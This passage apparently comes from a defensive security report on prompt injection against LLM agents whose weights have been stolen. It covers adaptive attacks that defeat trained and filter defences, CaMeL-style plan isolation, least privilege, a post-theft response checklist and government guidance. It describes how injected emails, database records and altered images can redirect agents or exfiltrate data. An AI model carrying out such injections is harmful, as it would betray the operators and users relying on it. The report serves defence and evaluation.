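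Defences based on training did no better. Fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, but attacks adapted to it succeeded 96% of the time. Circuit-breaker training had modestly reduced the success of attacks carried over from a base model, but it failed every time against an attacker that used reinforcement learning. The researchers acknowledge one exception in image models, where training that searches for new attacks as it runs has produced real robustness, but only against the kinds of attack included in the search.

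A low success rate for a single attempt gives less protection than it seems to, because a thief with the weights could make a hundred attempts in private. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments. An adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

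### Relying on a secret

A thief who has only the weights doesn't know the operator's filters, system prompt or any random changes the operator's software makes to incoming text. None of these studies measured how long these details stay secret once a system is deployed, but they give some idea of how the secrecy is lost.

**Separately stored filters.** Attacks on PIGuard, a small model that detects injections, succeeded less often in a study where the attacker couldn't see the filter's output. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the attacker received the filter's score for every attempt and succeeded 71% of the time. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker saw only whether each injection worked and did not know which defence was in use. This attacker's injections succeeded 28% of the time against PIGuard on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, while fixed attacks never succeeded.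 The two studies used different agents and search methods, so secrecy may not explain the whole gap.

A private filter can therefore stay useful until the attacker has seen the results of enough live attempts. That could happen quickly if the attacker can see when an attempt succeeds, for example because a payment arrives in their account. It could take much longer if the attacker writes to a ministry and never learns what the ministry's assistant did. A public filter such as Llama Guard doesn't provide this delay, because the attacker can get a copy and test attacks against it beforehand.

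**Secret prompts.** The system prompt will probably stay secret for less time than anything else the operator hides, because the model receives it with every request and may repeat it to someone who asks the right question. Staff and contractors also know it. An operator should assume that a determined attacker has the prompt or has built attacks that work with many prompts.

A defence called MELON relies on a different hidden prompt. It runs the agent a second time with a dummy request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls both times, those calls probably came from the outside text, and MELON raises an alarm. Attackers who knew nothing about MELON still succeeded 76% of the time, because some of their injections happened to work only in the real run. Knowing how it worked raised their success rate by 19 percentage points, to 95%.

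**Randomised preprocessing** rewords or reformats each letter in a randomly chosen way before the model reads it. The attacker can't know the choice in advance, but can look for an injection that survives many of the possible changes. Suppose the software picks at random from ten kinds of change, and an injection built on unaltered letters survives only one of them, so it gets through 10% of the time. A thief who learns the ten kinds can test injections against all of them on the stolen copy and search for one that survives six, which would get through 60% of the time. The thief may not need the exact list, since altered pictures built to survive one purifier (software that cleans images before a model reads them) often survived others.

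The operator can change all three secrets much faster than it can change the model. Changing the secrets forces the thief to guess again, but it doesn't limit the damage from a correct guess.

### Keeping outside text from choosing actions

The best-known attempt to limit that damage is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Willison's suggestion in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) to divide an agent's work between two models, one that plans and never reads outside text and another that reads outside text but has no tools.

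Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, uses the example of a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. An attacker could have written that email.

| Step | What happens | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program | Nothing |
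| Fetch | An interpreter, the software that runs the program, gets the email and labels it as outside material | The text of the email |
| Extract | The reading model returns an address, which the interpreter labels as derived from the email | The address |
| Send | The interpreter sends the reminder if the address is on a trusted list, and otherwise asks the user | Nothing, unless the user approves |

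If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the system won't do it, because the program has no such step and the reading model can't add one. The attacker can still make the reading model return the wrong address. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that Willison's original design had no protection against this. CaMeL adds labels that record where each value came from and who may see it, and checks them before every tool call.

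The design could therefore still protect the system after a theft. A thief with the exact weights might find an email that always makes the reading model return an address the thief chose. The thief would then control one value in one planned message, and the interpreter would still check the recipient. The thief could also study the planning model indefinitely, but could get text to it only if a user pasted outside material into a request.

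### What CaMeL achieved and what it cost

According to Narisetty and colleagues, none of the kinds of injection CaMeL was meant to stop succeeded in the original tests. With OpenAI's o3 as the model, an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The CaMeL agent used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

The loss of seven percentage points probably understates how much CaMeL limits an agent. CaMeL fixes the plan before any data is read, but *AgentDyn* (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan. A ministry's assistant, for example, might open a letter and find that the important part is in an annex. An ordinary agent would open the annex, but one using CaMeL can do so only if its plan already included that step.

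*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger loss on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. Giving each agent CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures came from agents committing to a plan too early. In others, an agent that could not find the requested data returned data for a similar machine or period, and the program continued as normal.

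They also found a security gap between agents. In one test, a user asked a group of agents to send Julie a summary of job applicants, and a database record contained an instruction to email the data elsewhere. The database agent and the coordinating agent both followed their plans. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to a messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap by sending instructions and outside data between agents through separate channels.

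| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with separate channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*Attack success rates in a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, with 949 attacked tasks per cell.*

The separate channels lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points. The researchers ran CaMeL without any rules about recipients, so the attacks' low success rates come from the fixed plans alone. But the attacks were AgentDojo's standard ones, which already failed against undefended GPT-5.5, and nobody adapted them to CaMeL. One of the researchers helped design CaMeL. The argument about what outside text can reach is stronger evidence for the design, but it depends on the interpreter working correctly.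 Peters-Gill and colleagues concede that their interpreter can fail to track a value's origin when outside data affects it only indirectly.

Imitations of CaMeL may not give the same protection. *INFUSE* (2026) describes a simplified version for agents that run commands on a computer. This version set the permitted commands and data flows from the user's request alone, but did not replace the agent with a planner and an interpreter. It did not clearly reduce the attack success rate. The result applies only to that adaptation, but an operator who buys a "CaMeL-style" product should ask whether the model that chooses actions can still read outside text.

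Other recent work tries to make fixed plans more practical. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds software that checks the whole program before any tool runs. For example, a security team might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If some path through the program skips the approval, the software reports that path and the planning model tries again. The check can reject some safe plans. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that agents often have to change their plans as they work. It proposes letting a model judge such changes, but only from short, structured descriptions instead of raw outside text. This makes the agent more useful, but security again depends partly on a model's judgement.

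### Least privilege

A simpler limit is to give an agent only the tools and data it needs for its task, which security specialists call least privilege. An assistant that summarises letters doesn't need permission to send email. Someone with its weights might find an injection that makes it write a command to forward the mailbox, but the software running the assistant wouldn't execute it.

A system called Progent sets such limits separately for each task. Its developers reported that it reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues tested it again with a small Qwen2.5 model and found a reduction from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to trick Progent into widening the permissions succeeded slightly less often, at 2.6%, possibly because its milder wording also persuaded the agent less often. The agent completed 27% of its tasks instead of 45%. The researchers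 work for a company that builds this kind of defence, and they did not try a white-box attack. Progent also lets a language model that has read outside text update the permissions, which is a weak point that a thief could study.

Ma and colleagues independently tested five defences that had nearly stopped fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini, and their adaptive attacker weakened all but Progent. They also found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user told the agent to do whatever the document said instead of naming an action. An official who asks for a summary of a letter is therefore safer than one who asks the assistant to "deal with" it.

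Narrow permissions don't stop an attacker who needs only the permitted tools. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that even when a sandbox restricts what an agent can reach, an injection can put sensitive data into a plausible message if the agent is allowed to send email. Checking where the data came from, as CaMeL does, helps prevent this.

### Human approval

Human approval can stop a harmful action only if the approver can tell what the action will do. Ordinary software should copy the real recipient, amount or record into the approval request. If the model writes the explanation, a prompt injection can make a harmful action sound routine.

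Willison also warns that users who are asked for approval too often may start agreeing to everything, and notes that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email when jet-lagged. An operator could reserve approval for actions that are hard to undo or that send data to a new recipient. Xiang and colleagues would also ask the user when their intention is unclear, since even a perfect model could not resolve that alone. CaMeL needs approval for some ordinary work too. If an official wants every meeting request added to a calendar, outside text has to trigger the action, and somebody has to decide which requests to trust.

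### Wrong summaries and misread images

According to Narisetty and colleagues, Debenedetti and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that affect only text. A letter can still make the reading model produce a false summary, which the interpreter then delivers to the official as planned, without any forbidden action. An aerial photograph can likewise make the model report buses instead of lorries. Outside data can also determine which of several planned steps an agent takes. If the program is written to close a case when the letter is a withdrawal, a letter that the reading model mistakes for a withdrawal can get the case closed.

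Careful design can contain some of these errors. In the bus stop consultation, the program could give the reading model one letter at a time and use ordinary software to count the results. An injection in the shop owner's letter could then falsify only that letter's entry, rather than the entire count, as it could if the model read all the letters together.

The operator also needs a check that doesn't depend on the stolen model. If the assistant has wrongly recorded 40 of 400 letters and an official reads 20 chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one error is about 88% ($1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$). If only one letter is wrong, the chance falls to 5%, but one error matters less than 40. For the lorries, a radar image or a report from someone on the ground could contradict the altered photograph. A second language model reading the same photograph would be a weaker check, since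 the attack may fool both models.

### What to do after a theft

RAND's guide to securing deployed models recommends encryption, restricted access and secure servers, all of which come too late once a copy has left. The evidence on attacks suggests this order for an operator who learns of a theft:

1. Restrict the agents the same day. Withdraw tools that send, pay or delete, or put a person in front of them, and save the logs. This limits the harm from attacks the thief has already prepared, even though nobody knows yet what they look like. It costs staff time and delays work.
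2. Replace any passwords and keys the intruder may have seen, while the developer closes the route the intruder used. This blocks simpler attacks that need no adversarial input and makes it harder to steal the next version.
3. Find out what left. The operator needs to know which version the thief has and whether filters, prompts or a fine-tuned add-on went with it. The answer shows how closely the thief can imitate the deployed system, and which other users of the model need a warning.
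4. Change the filters, prompts and preprocessing, and store the new ones away from the weights. This may take days and buys time, because the thief's tests no longer match the deployed system. Failed attacks may also start to appear in the logs.
5. Search the logs from the likely date of the theft onwards for unusual tool calls, and check the documents that came before them. Reversing a false record or a wrong payment may matter more than blocking the next attempt. An attack that only distorted a summary will leave no unusual call, so staff should also recheck important decisions against the original documents.
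6. Retrain or replace the model. This is the slowest step, and the only one that makes the stolen copy itself a poorer guide to the model in service.
7. Give the agents their tools back one at a time, starting with those whose actions are easy to reverse. Tools that nobody missed should stay withdrawn, because the operator may never hear about the next theft.

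## What does government guidance say about adversaries who know the deployed model?

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the equipment and learns how it works. Only the key should need to stay secret, because an army can change a key much faster than it can replace all its cipher equipment. Security engineers still use this rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, when they decide what a tester may know.

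For an AI system, the equivalent assumption is that the attacker has the weights. Governments have published a lot of advice on AI security since 2023, but most of it is about keeping the weights from leaking, and very little deals with an attacker who already has them.

### What could serve as the key?

A cryptographic key works because nobody can guess it, a nearly correct guess is useless, and the owner can easily replace it. A 128-bit key has $2^{128} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values, and with a good cipher, decrypting a message with a key that is wrong in a single bit produces nonsense. Most secrets in an AI system lack at least one of these properties.

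| Candidate for the key | Value of a near guess | Cost of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | High, since attacks built on a base model often work on fine-tuned versions | Months of work, and every customer has to test again |
| System prompt | High, since an attacker can look for text that works with many prompts | Minutes |
| Private filter | Uncertain, since a similar public filter may be a good stand-in | Days or longer |
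| Random choice among ten ways of rewording a letter | High, since one injection may survive several of them | None, since the software chooses again for each letter |
| Password or signing key that authorises an action | None | Minutes |

An ordinary password or signing key that the model never sees is the best candidate for a secret that stolen weights won't reveal. If a ministry's software changes a record only after an official logs in and approves the change, someone who knows every weight still can't supply the login. This protects the record but not the summary that the official reads before approving.

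The comparison with ciphers has another limit. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) notes that cryptographers can prove some methods secure under stated conditions, while nobody has such proofs for widely used machine learning methods. It also cites a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of misbehaving in a certain way, some prompt will make it do so. A cipher designer can publish the design and gain confidence as experts fail to break it, but publishing a model's weights would mainly help people break the model. Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore a reason to test a model as though its weights had leaked, but not a reason to release them.

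### NIST's classification of attacks

Vassilev and colleagues wrote their report for NIST, with contributors from the American and British government institutes for AI safety and security. They classify attacks on AI systems partly by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. Vassilev and colleagues concede that this is a very strong assumption, but recommend using it to test a system against the worst case and to evaluate defences. Their definition also includes attackers who know which defences are in place and adapt to them.

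Under this definition, someone who stole only the weights would be a grey-box attacker, because Vassilev and colleagues use that label for people who know a model's parameters but not its training data. The label makes little difference to the search, since calculating gradients doesn't require the training data. It matters more when a supplier claims to have done white-box testing, because in NIST's sense the testers should have known about the filters and other defences, which many thieves wouldn't.

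Vassilev and colleagues also explain that copying a model is often a step towards other attacks, because someone who learns its weights and architecture can launch more powerful ones. Preventing the copying therefore helps prevent those attacks. But they are writing about copying through queries, not theft, and they note that well-resourced attackers can get around limits on queries.

These documents leave break-ins to conventional cybersecurity guidance. This may explain why so little official advice covers the use of stolen weights to attack the deployed system. Cybersecurity specialists write about preventing theft and machine learning specialists write about adversarial inputs, but this attack involves both.

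Some of NIST's advice still fits this threat. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume a model will produce malicious output if malicious people can access it, and limit the damage that output can do. They also warn that tests may miss failures that someone with more time, resources or luck would find. A thief with a private copy of the model has more time to test it than almost anyone using the public service.

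### Advice from the Five Eyes agencies

NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) is a joint publication with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is intended for owners of national security systems and for defence contractors. It applies to organisations that run AI from an outside developer on their own servers or in a private cloud. It explicitly excludes organisations that use AI deployed by someone else, such as a ministry that subscribes to a supplier's service instead of running its own copy of the model.

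The agencies call weights a "particularly critical component to protect", mainly because of the computing power, data and research that went into them. They recommend measures such as requiring two people to authorise access, keeping weights in a separate vault and storing encryption keys in dedicated hardware. They also recommend watching for repetitive or very frequent inputs, which may reveal someone using the model's answers to refine an attack, but not a thief who refines the attack offline using the stolen weights.

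The agencies come close to Kerckhoffs's principle when they advise network defenders to assume that a breach is inevitable or has already happened. But they apply this assumption to intruders in the network, not to what an intruder could learn from the model. For example, they recommend that operators be able to return quickly to the last good version of a compromised system. This repairs an altered model, but after a theft, restoring the same weights doesn't help, and restoring an older version may bring back failures the developer had fixed.

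An operator could still use the advice to prepare for this threat. NSA and its partners want the developer to supply a threat model, which describes likely attackers and what they might do. They also recommend adversarial testing after any change to the model and a full evaluation before a new version goes into service. A ministry could insist that the threat model include an attacker who has the weights and that the testers have them too. The agencies don't specify how much testers should know.

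The advice from NSA and its partners expands on *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published with international partners in 2023. It credits those guidelines for measures such as checking that nobody has altered a release, cleaning inputs and watching for attempts to extract data from a model. These measures help against tampering and suspicious queries, but they wouldn't reveal an offline search for attacks.

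The NCSC's later advice on prompt injection, from December 2025, is more useful against a thief, although it is not about theft. The NCSC argued that developers may never eliminate prompt injection, so it recommended using ordinary software to limit what a model can do after an injection succeeds. Those limits work just as well when the attacker has the weights.

Other joint guidance addresses different problems. A 2025 publication by several of the same agencies mainly covers protecting the data used to train and operate AI systems, and the American agencies' September 2026 advisory covers copying models through queries.

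### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST is writing a series of AI overlays, which adapt selected security controls from its SP 800-53 catalogue to particular kinds of systems. In a discussion draft, NIST (2026) warns that leaked information about a model can lead to more sophisticated attacks that stop the model from performing its function. Of the government guidance discussed here, this warning comes closest to explaining why stolen weights are a concern.

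The proposed measures make little use of this idea. The discussion of leaks concentrates on people who extract information through the deployed application. NIST also suggests that an organisation set standards for resistance to "known attack types" and deploy only models that meet them. Resistance to known attacks could give false confidence, as it did to the developers of the defences broken in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The draft calls for developers to keep their threat models up to date, and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the system, is listed as a possible addition.

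The January outline covers only predictive AI, and its examples are machine maintenance and screening job applicants. It also assumes that a security failure would do only moderate harm, but a failure in many defence systems may do more. Overlays for language models, agents and AI developers are due later, and NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027.

NIST planned to publish the first full drafts of the overlays by the end of June 2026, but in late October the January outline was still the latest document on its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* page. The only recent change to the page was the project's name, after a presidential order required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

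### What the guidance requires

| Guidance | White-box attackers named? | Testing against them required? | Action by customers after a theft of weights | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's classification of attacks (2025) | Yes, as the worst case | No, but recommended for judging defences | None | No |
| NSA and partners (2024) | No | No; adversarial testing with unspecified knowledge | Only general incident response | No |
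| NIST's overlay for predictive AI (2026 draft) | No, but it warns that leaks can help attackers | No; threat modelling, and perhaps penetration testing | None | No |

An agency can follow all of this advice without testing its system against someone who has the weights. It can also choose how much to follow. Vassilev and colleagues say their guidance is voluntary and has no force of law, and NIST invites organisations to use "as many – or as few" of the overlays' suggestions as apply to them.

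Voluntary advice can gain force in other ways, such as when a buyer writes it into a contract. The law firm Crowell & Moring says in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* that another draft from NIST, the Cyber AI Profile, could become a de facto benchmark that regulators, federal agencies and people suing over a breach use to judge whether an organisation took enough care. If the benchmark leaves out stolen weights, an organisation could meet it and still be unprepared for this threat.

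The same alert notes that the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 orders the Pentagon to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it acquires, covering risks such as tampering and theft. Unlike the advice from NIST and NSA, this is a legal duty, and the department is supposed to include the standards in its requirements for contractors. How much the framework helps against a thief will depend on whether the department only tries to prevent theft or also tests what an attacker could do with a stolen model.

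The biggest gap in the table is guidance on what customers should do after a theft. A ministry can't respond by restricting its agents or changing its filters if it hasn't heard about the theft, and the developer may want to keep it quiet. NSA and its partners recommend considering security when drafting contracts for AI products. A ministry could use the contract to require prompt notice of any suspected theft, including which version was taken and whether any filters or prompts were taken with it. It could also ask for the results of tests by people who had the weights and knew the defences. A large government customer could probably get such terms more easily than a small agency.

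### The case for keeping things secret

Keeping some details secret is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, as long as security doesn't rely on that secrecy. Having to guess the filters and system prompt can still slow a thief down. Vassilev and colleagues list several ways to make attacks harder, including releasing less information to the public, limiting queries and returning less detail with each answer, but they note that such measures can also interfere with legitimate uses.

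Secrecy may be more useful to an AI operator than to a cipher designer. A good cipher remains almost as secure after its design becomes public, while most defences for AI models get much weaker once the attacker knows how they work. The value of a particular secret depends on how much protection it adds and whether that protection will last.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured the value of keeping secret whether an image classifier is "defended", meaning that it has any protection against adversarial images. Their simulated attacker doesn't have the target's weights, so it has to build each image on a surrogate model, which can be defended or undefended.

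The study used 181 classifiers and nine attack methods. Some of the classifiers worked with CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, and the rest with ImageNet, a set of larger pictures in a thousand categories. On average, attacks worked better when the surrogate and the target were both defended or both undefended. For one method, VNI-FGSM, the ImageNet results were:

| Attack built on | Errors by undefended targets | Errors by defended targets |
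|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

*Without an attack, undefended targets misclassified 24.22% of the pictures and defended ones 28.34%.*

If the operator announces that its classifier is defended, the attacker uses a defended surrogate and causes errors on 36.41% of pictures. The error rate is 58.16% if the operator announces an undefended classifier and the attacker uses an undefended surrogate. An operator that has to announce its choice therefore does better with the defended classifier.

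An operator that can keep its choice secret does slightly better by choosing at random. Let $q$ be the probability that it uses an undefended classifier. The best value of $q$ makes both surrogates equally good for the attacker:

$$58.16q + 30.01(1-q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1-q).$$

This gives $q \approx 0.215$, so the operator should use an undefended classifier about 22% of the time. The average error rate is then 36.07%, whichever surrogate the attacker chooses. Secrecy lowers the error rate by 0.34 percentage points, or about one error in every 300 attacked pictures.

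Across both image datasets and all nine methods, disclosure helped the attacker in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best method, disclosure made no difference on CIFAR-10 and helped the attacker by 0.18 points on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that even a little transparency can harm security. They are right, but the harm here is small enough that many operators could reasonably accept it in return for openness.

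The example also fits Kerckhoffs's principle better than the study's framing suggests. The operator could publish the 22% figure without losing anything, because the attacker does equally well with either surrogate. Only the result of each random choice has to stay secret. The published odds correspond to a cipher's design, and the random choice to its key. Transparency hurts the operator in Fenaux and colleagues' study because the operator there has to reveal the choice itself.

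The attacker's choice of surrogate mattered much more than the operator's disclosure. On CIFAR-10, the VNI-FGSM attack raised defended targets' error rate by 3.4 points when built on an undefended surrogate and by 17.2 points when built on a defended one. An attacker can get this advantage without any disclosure from the operator, by assuming that the target is defended. Earlier tests generally used undefended surrogates, so they made defended classifiers look safer than they were.

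The attacker doesn't need an especially strong surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers by how well they resisted white-box attacks, then used one from each tenth of the ranking as a surrogate. A surrogate's resistance poorly predicted how well attacks built on it transferred.

Awad and colleagues found that hardened models were better surrogates for attacking ordinary models too, but Fenaux and colleagues found that undefended surrogates were much better for that purpose. Fenaux and colleagues allowed smaller changes to each pixel, at most 3.1% of the brightness range compared with 6%, which may explain part of the difference.

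### Should an agency hide which model it uses?

Fenaux and colleagues didn't test this. They assume that operators can prevent white-box attacks by keeping the model secret, so their attacker never has the target's own weights. That assumption fails once the weights are stolen, and hiding which model is in use could then help far more than hiding whether it is defended.

Suppose three models from different companies suit a ministry equally well, and a thief can steal only one. In this invented example, the thief's best injection works 60% of the time on the stolen model and 10% of the time on each of the others. If the ministry announces its choice, the thief steals that model and succeeds 60% of the time. If the ministry chooses at random and keeps the choice secret, the thief has to guess, and the average success rate falls to about 27%. If the injection transfers better and works 40% of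 the time on the other two models, secrecy only lowers the average to about 47%.

Keeping the deployed model's identity secret would be difficult. The Pentagon, for example, has publicly named the suppliers on GenAI.mil. Even where a contract is confidential, users may be able to learn the model's name by asking it. Someone who can see its answers could also use its mistakes on under-trained tokens to help narrow down which model it is. A thief could also steal a second model.

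Concealment also has disadvantages for the public. Citizens may want to know which company's product reads their letters, and journalists can't ask about a model's known faults if they don't know where it is used. Agencies that hide their choice of model from each other can't share test results or warnings. A ministry could reduce these disadvantages by telling auditors and other agencies but not the public, although each additional person who knows makes a leak more likely.

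It may be more practical to name the suppliers but conceal details that are easy to change, such as the exact version and the filters. The ministry could even announce that it uses three models and have software secretly choose one for each letter. An attacker who had stolen one of the models would then have a one-in-three chance of reaching it with a single letter, and about a 70% chance of reaching it at least once with three letters ($1 - (2/3)^3 \approx 0.70$). Because a persistent attacker will probably reach the stolen model, the ministry would have to test each of the three against someone who has its weights.
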